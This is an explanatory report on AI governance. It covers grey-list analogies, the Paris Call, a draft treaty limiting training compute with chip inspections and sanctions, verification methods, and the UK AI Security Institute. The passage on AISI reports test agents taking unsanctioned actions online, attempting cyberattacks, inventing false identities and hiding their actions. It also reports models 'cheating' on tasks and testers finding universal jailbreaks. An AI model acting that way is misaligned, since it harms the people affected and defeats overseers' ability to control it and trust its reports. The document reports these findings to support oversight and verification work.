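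Banks elsewhere become more careful with a grey-listed country because they face fines at home if they handle criminal money, even though the listing does not require anyone to stop doing business there. They ask customers from the country for more documents, charge them more or drop them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its yearly output.

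Such estimates are uncertain, because countries with weak controls often have other problems that put investors off. But governments want to avoid the list. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing faster than others. The United Arab Emirates joined the grey list in March 2022, reformed its controls and left it in February 2024.

The task force has a clear standard, experts who check compliance and members who decide on listings, but it relies on private banks and national regulators to impose most of the penalties. The Paris Call has a standard but no comparable way to check compliance, list violators or penalise them.

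### Whether AI has an equivalent source of pressure

A grey list of countries would work badly for AI. A small country has good reason to satisfy foreign banks because it needs them more than they need it. But the leading AI developers are mainly in the United States and China, and most other countries depend on their models. If a group of middle-sized countries grey-listed the United States, their own companies might suffer more than American ones.

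A list of developers or models would be more practical. The board could name developers that refused independent evaluation, or their models, and governments, banks and hospitals could then refuse to buy from them. Suppose a developer saves €20 million by skipping a test and sells €500 million worth of services a year to such customers. If being listed reduced those sales by a tenth, and half of the lost €50 million would have been profit, the developer would lose €25 million, more than it saved.

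But buyers would need a reason to act on the list. Banks avoid listed countries because their own regulators punish carelessness. A hospital that buys an AI model from a listed developer faces no comparable penalty, and it may have few alternatives that work as well. Governments could give buyers a reason by making evaluation a condition of public contracts. Insurers could also charge more to cover companies that use models from listed developers, though they would need good evidence that those models caused more losses.

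Restricting access to computer chips would put stronger pressure on developers. A developer cannot train a leading model without large numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Nvidia, the main designer, is American. The Netherlands, a signatory of the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips. But the Dutch government would be unlikely to cut off chip production to enforce a non-binding declaration, and the United States can use its export controls for its own ends.

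There are therefore possible ways to put pressure on AI developers, but none is equivalent to banks' fear of their regulators. The EU comes closest because it can exclude a model from a large market. If the EU wrote a technology board's standards into its own rules, developers would have to follow them to sell in Europe, even if their governments had not joined the board.

### Negotiations at the end of 2026

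The EU has renewed its push for a global pact on AI. A pact would serve its own interests, since companies that must meet European rules would prefer their competitors elsewhere to face similar costs. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was one of the leaders who signed the September statement.

The United States and China have opened a separate channel. Senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

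Unlike the Paris Call, these talks bring together the two governments with the most influence over leading developers. An incident channel could let one government warn the other about an AI agent attacking computers in both countries, but it would not let either check whether the other had reported everything. Smaller countries might also learn of a danger late because they are not part of the talks.

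Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to put AI at the forefront of its discussions, and has offered the expertise of AISI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The G20 is a natural place to propose a Technology Stability Board, since it created the Financial Stability Board and includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the proposal.

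The G7 may be less useful in the coming year, because the United States takes over its presidency from France in 2027. Japan could also resist detailed common rules. Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. She might still accept a board that sets shared tests and lets each government choose its own penalties.

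### Do declarations prepare the way for rules?

The practical case for starting with declarations is that governments can agree on them quickly and companies can sign them too. The Paris meeting took place only seven weeks after the September statement. A treaty normally binds only states, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call themselves. Because they promised to comply with national standards, they could find it embarrassing to oppose every new one as unnecessary.

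Declarations can also produce the shared terms that later rules need. Two governments cannot compare incident reports if only one of them counts near misses. An agreed classification would help them even if no treaty followed. Countries that stay out at first may also join later. The United States did not support an earlier Paris Call, on cyberspace security, when Macron launched it in 2018, but joined three years later.

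Critics can argue that the Paris Call adds little to earlier agreements. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had already agreed at Bletchley Park in England to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. The Paris Call refers to the Seoul commitments but omits the companies' promise there to hold back models they could not make safe enough. The French non-profit CeSIA argues that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

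Signing a declaration could also take the place of harder decisions. A minister who has just announced an international agreement may feel less pressure to pay for a regulator, and a company can point to its signature when legislators propose a binding rule. This effect is difficult to prove, because nobody knows which laws governments would have passed otherwise. SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, still signed the Paris Call, so at least one campaigner did not see the declaration and binding law as alternatives.

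The financial examples support starting with declarations only if regular work follows. The Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force both began as political agreements, but they also acquired staff, written standards and repeated reviews. The French communiqué on the Paris Call gave no timetable, according to Libnanews. The Call's signatories could make a modest start without a treaty by publishing each year which developers had let independent evaluators test their newest models, for how long and with what access.

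## A draft treaty with verification and sanctions

The leaders who called for control of advanced AI at the UN in September 2026 wanted a way to check compliance but proposed no sanctions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan for a treaty with both verification and sanctions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their draft would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty, and they call its numbers best guesses.

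### What the draft bans and monitors

Nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the draft limits the computing that goes into training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
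| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Companies could keep running those models but could not retrain them heavily. A technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

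To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member would move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything. Members would update a register of chip types, quantities, locations and serial numbers every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had watched their destruction.

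Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or let developers train models outside monitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each government would have to penalise researchers who broke the rules.

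### From a question to a military strike

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A suspected breach would lead to increasingly severe steps:

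1. The suspicious member asks for an explanation. The other must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days.
2. The Council may order a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and other members may watch it and search departing vehicles in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
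3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

A member could skip the milder steps in an emergency, and would not need the Council's permission before a strike. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. This goes beyond the usual remedies for a broken treaty, which do not include force.

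A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

### How many chips inspectors would have to find

The training limit becomes easier to picture as a number of chips running for a number of days. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers can use for training. Suppose that it achieves half of that in practice, or 0.99 × 10^15. A run at the limit then takes

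10^24 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.01 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 11,700 chip-days

One chip would need 11,700 days, so 11,700 chips would need one day. The table applies this to clusters of different sizes, using the 2025 price and a power draw of 700 watts per chip. It excludes cooling and the loss of efficiency in large clusters.

| H100s | Cost of chips | Power for chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
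|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 11 kilowatts | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 70 kilowatts | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 700 kilowatts | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 megawatts | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The 16-chip rule fits the training ban well, because the largest cluster that needs no declaration would take two years to reach the training limit. Hidden clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the hard cases. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

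They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if the total were only 100,000 and inspectors found 99 percent of them, someone who gathered the remaining 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in 12 days.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite research that puts the past reduction at a factor of three each year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take, after *t* years,

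10^24 ÷ 3^t FLOP

That is about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. A few months later the figure falls below 10^22, where the draft requires no monitoring. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could then do in a week what would take it two years today.

Governments could lower the limits each year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. If the 16-chip threshold fell at the same rate, it would cover clusters of about five chips after a year and a single chip after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

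This is their main reason for restricting research. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could undermine the treaty before its members had time to react.

### Ways to detect a breach

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks for inspectors: checking that declared computing did what its operator claims, and checking that nobody is using undeclared chips. The table shows that no method does both reliably. Its judgements on readiness draw on Baker and colleagues' report and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

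| Method | What it can detect | What defeats it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from sales or factory records | Smuggling, false records, chips sold before tracking began | Records and counts work now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared or missing chips at a known site | Unknown sites, refusal of access | Ready if governments allow access |
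| Checks on declared workloads | Banned training disguised as permitted work | Code or data designed to fool the check | Needs years of research |
| Energy and satellite evidence | Large hidden data centres | Small or scattered clusters, sites disguised as power-hungry factories | Ready for large sites |
| Interviews | Contradictions and secret projects | Staff who lie well or know little | Simple and already used in other fields |
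| Whistleblower programmes | Almost any breach that insiders know about | Loyalty, fear, very small teams | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Almost any breach | Good secrecy, evidence that other states cannot check | Already in use |

Workload checks matter most at declared sites, where inspectors can see the chips but not what they are calculating. The operator would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. They would then check whether the chips' unexplained time was long enough for a banned run.

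Inspectors would have little margin for error. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and a banned run needs only 11,700, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the centre's capacity to rule one out. If ten such centres could train a model together, each would need to hide only 0.4 percent of its capacity.

A cheaper safeguard is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. That would prevent a very large training run, but by the calculation above, 128 H100s could reach the draft's limit on their own in about three months. Enforcing this treaty would require much smaller groups.

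Much of the research on verification has a related problem. Baker and colleagues, for example, study rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit. Methods that could catch a project of that size might miss a smaller one that still broke the draft treaty.

Using several methods together would help. Suppose that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

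1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

Three equally good technical methods would raise this to 88 percent. (The figures are invented.) In practice, a government would weaken all three human methods at once by keeping its staff small and loyal. The technical methods would be valuable because they fail for different reasons, but Baker and colleagues warn that, without substantial further research, most of them could be circumvented.

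### Chips that report or refuse a task

An AI chip could help with verification by recording its work in a form that its owner cannot alter. Engineers could also place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if opened. This "guarantee processor" could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared task or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

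*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two ways to use such a device. It could report what the chip is doing and leave governments to respond, or it could enforce a rule itself by blocking any training job above an agreed size. A device that enforces rules can act without waiting for a court or council. But it can check only the calculation, not how people use the results, and the same answer about a virus might help a doctor or a terrorist.

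Rivals would also have to trust the device. The report suggests that two groups of countries could each supply a processor, and that the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would watch the factories and closely examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding a compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. A hundred compromised H100s could exceed the draft's training limit within four months.

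The rules inside the chips would need updates, and whoever approved the updates would gain power over everyone else's computing. If every government had to sign each update, any one of them could threaten to let all the chips lock by refusing. A country that had secretly escaped the rules might veto a repair while its rivals remained bound. The report considers agreements based on reporting more stable because the other side could respond as soon as it discovered a breach.

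None of this hardware is ready for a treaty between hostile powers. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that chip security that would deter a state from cheating would take two to five more years to develop. Making new chips or adapting old ones would then take more time. Until then, the draft relies mainly on inspectors inside data centres and requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify.

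### When states comply without a world police

No higher authority can force the United States and China to keep an agreement, but each can punish the other for a breach. Game theorists study this situation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In any single round, each player does better by breaking the agreement, but both do worse if they both break it than if they both keep it.

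The race payoffs described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fit this pattern, with 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races and 2 if both do. Suppose that a round lasts a year and that each side keeps the treaty until it detects a breach, after which both race forever. A side that cheats gains 1 unit that year (4 instead of 3). If its rival detects the breach, the cheating side loses 1 unit every year after that (2 instead of 3).

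Let *δ* be a state's patience, meaning the value it places today on one unit next year. Losing a unit every year from next year costs δ ÷ (1 − δ) in today's terms. If *q* is the probability of detection, keeping the treaty pays when

q × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + q)

| Probability of detection | Patience needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Better verification therefore lets less patient governments cooperate. A severe punishment achieves little if nobody discovers the breach, as in the deterrence condition for companies.

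A government's patience also depends on whether it expects another round. If it values next year's payoffs at 0.9 times this year's but thinks a successful breach has a 50 percent chance of leaving its rival unable to retaliate, its effective patience falls to 0.45. It would then cheat even if detection were certain. The prospect of a decisive lead makes an AI treaty more fragile than a trade agreement, in which both sides expect to keep trading.

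*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has a one-round model that suits such a race better. The treaty is stable if

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

where *W* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the present balance, *D* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *P* is the chance that the first to defect wins. If winning is worth 1.5 times the present balance and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the treaty holds as long as *P* is below 74 percent. If winning is worth twice the present balance, *P* must be below 56 percent. The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, and the report concedes that a more realistic ranking could make defection more tempting.

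Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the pro-racing payoffs and argue that the dangers of a race leave even the likely winner worse off. If leaders agreed with them and valued racing alone at less than 3, neither would gain by breaking the treaty first.

A threat to race forever is also dangerous because an inspector's mistake could end a treaty that both sides had kept. The draft reduces that risk by allowing five days for an explanation. A smaller punishment that ended when the other side complied again would also reduce it.

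### What nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties offer

Scher and colleagues borrow much of their inspection system from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it supports, has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built weapons despite UN sanctions. In response to that failure, the draft would require a departing country to give up its chips first, though it is hard to see how others could enforce this against a large country.

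Nuclear safeguards are a weaker precedent for inspecting great powers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is closer to what the draft requires. In the first few years of the 1991 START I treaty, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory. However, missiles are easier to count than calculations, and neither country's economy depended on them.

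The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to all its members and lets inspectors into private chemical plants. It also inspired the draft's challenge inspections, but the draft makes them easier to block. The convention's inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop them, while the draft's require approval from every Council member. Even the convention's stronger rule has had little use, since no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. The members' response to a grave breach by Syria was also mild. They suspended the country's voting rights in 2021 after inspectors concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

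The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer relied more on trade restrictions. Its members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty unless those countries showed they met its rules. A country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers, while poorer countries that joined received money to help them comply. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

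The draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders works the same way, and could be powerful because so few companies make advanced chips. But companies found substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whereas the draft offers no substitute for more capable AI. Cheating on the protocol also leaves traces in the air, which a secret training run does not. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

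### Could the treaty restrain the two powers that run it?

The United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres, or a finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects the actual distribution of power, and that both countries would insist on verifying compliance for themselves. They are probably right that neither would join without a veto. But the Council's formal procedure could then be enforced only against other countries. Enforcement between the two founding members would depend on retaliation, as in the repeated game.

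Secret projects are a related problem, because the countries best able to hide one would control the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without being detected. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

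A military strike on a data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, especially if both states have nuclear weapons. The draft's answer is that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, and that written limits on such attacks are safer than unwritten threats. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the target is a small country, though an attack on the wrong site would still be a disaster.

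The legal basis for such strikes is weaker than the draft suggests. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would hesitate to call a training run an armed attack. Members could agree not to treat the strikes as aggression, but this would not bind a country outside the treaty. The later review offers little protection, because an attacker on the Council could veto any finding against itself.

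### Concentrated power and limits set too early

Countries other than the United States and China would give up a great deal under the draft. American and Chinese inspectors could refuse any monitored training run in the world, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Each state would also have to track researchers whose work was close to the banned subjects, and an authoritarian government could use those records to control its critics.

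Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race is worse. They fear that superintelligence, if it obeyed its makers, would leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They would limit abuse of the treaty's powers by keeping them narrow and requiring several countries to approve their use. The comparison with a race supports the draft only if a race would leave so few people in control, and it does not explain why two governments should hold so many of the safeguards.

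Critics could also say that the limits come too early, since they would ban models that people already use safely and delay useful discoveries. Supporters could reply that waiting makes control harder, because once a model is dangerous to run, inspectors must watch every running copy as well as every attempt to train a new one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence. Developers have since released much more capable models, so by this argument the draft may already need stronger rules on running them.

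The case for stopping for decades also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept such a risk elsewhere. But this figure reflects opinion about an unprecedented event, and a less restrictive treaty might remove much of the risk. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years could help substantially, but are not confident that it would be long enough. Ending the pause could also be difficult, because the United States and China would both have to agree to change the treaty, and whichever was behind might prefer to keep it.

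The draft's supporters do not expect governments to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues outline gradual steps, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration and early work on tracking chips. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by limits once both sides had tested ways to verify them. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps but does not restrict what either country may train.

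## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most experienced government bodies testing advanced AI. It examines the models that developers choose to share, and it cannot make developers fix a fault or delay a release. It also has no right comparable to the one that inspectors would have under the draft treaty to enter data centres.

### From safety to security

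Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Sunak's reason for creating it: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note in Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The government wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that the most advanced models are themselves a security risk because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. AISI continued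 to work on loss of control after the change. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter to Parliament about the institute that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

AISI is part of the civil service, so ministers can change its task or budget without a new law. In early December 2026 its website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that may be out of date because Andy Burnham's government, which took office in July, has reorganised the departments. There is now a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has a cyber minister.

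AISI is larger than the EU's AI Office, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, but that money also has to pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### How AISI tests a model

A test begins when a developer agrees to give AISI access, usually some weeks before release. The developer also decides which version to provide, and whether to include one without safeguards.

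AISI's staff then set the model tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these include writing laboratory procedures in chemistry and biology, which AISI compares with the work of people with doctorates. Other tasks test whether a model could speed up AI research or copy itself to other computers. Specialists also try to break the model's safeguards by hand. For automated tests, AISI built a free software tool called Inspect, which several other institutes now use.

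AISI gives its findings to the developer privately, so that the company can fix weaknesses before criminals learn about them. It also works with Britain's security agencies and publishes some of its research. The developer decides whether to release the model, even if AISI thinks it is too dangerous. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in such a case.

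### What its findings have changed

The clearest evidence that this can work comes from OpenAI. In 2025 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unusually deep access, including versions of the models that did not refuse requests and the internal reasoning of its monitoring system. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. That September, OpenAI said it had responded by repairing the product, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests.

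This account comes from the company, which had an interest in appearing cooperative. But it is plausible, because the repairs cost little compared with the damage a publicised failure could have done. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI's testers now need much longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The improvement is not all due to AISI, since the companies also test their own safeguards.

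AISI also affects people other than developers. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed, Computer Weekly reported. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, used this finding to warn businesses to improve their defences, which a government can do without any power over the developer.

A problem found in the summer of 2026 was harder to fix. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. Because there were so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.4 percent, assuming the runs were independent and similar to one another. Eastern Eye reported in August that the agents had attempted cyberattacks, invented false identities and hidden what they were doing, all without being told to.

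The main consequence was that developers received the findings and could use them to strengthen their safeguards. No British authority had the power to fine a developer for the agents' behaviour, order it to withdraw a model or require proof that it had corrected the fault. In October the government said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. These methods may help future victims, but the plan places no duty on the companies that make the agents.

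The fault is also hard to repair because it is a tendency rather than a single hole in a filter. According to Mondaq (2026), AISI's research on "cheating", its term for a model breaking the rules of a task or going beyond it, suggests that this behaviour may become harder to detect as models improve. A developer could retrain a model until it passed AISI's test and still not know whether it would behave well elsewhere.

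### The American block of September 2026

AISI's access to unreleased models has never been certain. In April 2024, months after Sunak had announced that governments would test models before release, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute do so. Access then improved considerably. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

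Less than three months later, Anthropic withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The Financial Times reported this in early September, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

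Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to an American official cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

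Politico described this as a request to two companies about one institute, though some later reports call it a block on all foreign testers. The difference may have been small for the companies. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, explains that they had to choose between shutting out AISI and displeasing the White House. AISI could offer them useful tests but had no way to penalise a refusal. The US government, by contrast, had stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

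It is unclear how many models AISI missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but other reports name only Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

AISI regained its access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine). The interruption was short, but even a short one matters when a test has to fit between the end of training and the release date. Suppose a developer normally gives AISI a model 21 days before release. If an American review takes the first 17, AISI has four days left, and only the developer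 can decide to postpone the release. (The 21 days are invented.)

### Attempts to legislate

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make AISI more independent of ministers. The campaign group ControlAI notes that the government repeated the promise to give AISI a basis in statute when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals it published in January 2025. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the bill as a public safety measure that the government was already drafting.

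The bill never reached Parliament. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. They later discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant settling a second difficult subject first, and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed.

By October 2026 the government doubted that it needed a special law. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan told the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model.

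John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material, the owners can sue, but it has probably not committed a crime. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad and sold in Britain, which include almost all the leading ones.

Members of Parliament have proposed stricter measures. The table compares them with the government's own plans.

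| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's AI bill, promised in 2024 | Make testing agreements binding and put AISI on a statutory basis | Never introduced |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban superintelligence and monitor the resources that could help build it | Introduced in September by Alex Sobel, a backbench MP |
| "Kill switch" amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort | Proposed in the House of Lords; the government opposes them |
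| Government amendments to the same bill | Improve the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses | Announced in October, with important details undecided |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Create a regulator able to pause training and prohibit releases | Recommended by a Commons committee in November |

ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent human authorities. Unlike a computing threshold, this definition does not become obsolete when algorithms improve. But an authority would have to judge what a model could do, possibly before it was finished. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's help.

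The government rejected the kill switch, arguing that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse the same systems elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national shutdown power against a model running abroad, but a weaker one to using that power on an AI system in a British data centre that is disrupting a hospital or the electricity grid.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly regulates essential services, such as health, energy and water, and the data centres and IT companies that support them. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's October plans gave regulators no new powers and put no obligations on AI developers. She said that even the reporting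 of AI incidents might be left to the victims. A hospital can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, but the developer may have a record of everything its agent did.

The Commons committee wants to go much further. Its report of 18 November identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory access to models and weak protection for whistleblowers. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants rules that apply while a company is still developing a system. These rules would cover escapes during testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

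### The letter to the Prime Minister

Eleven days later AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

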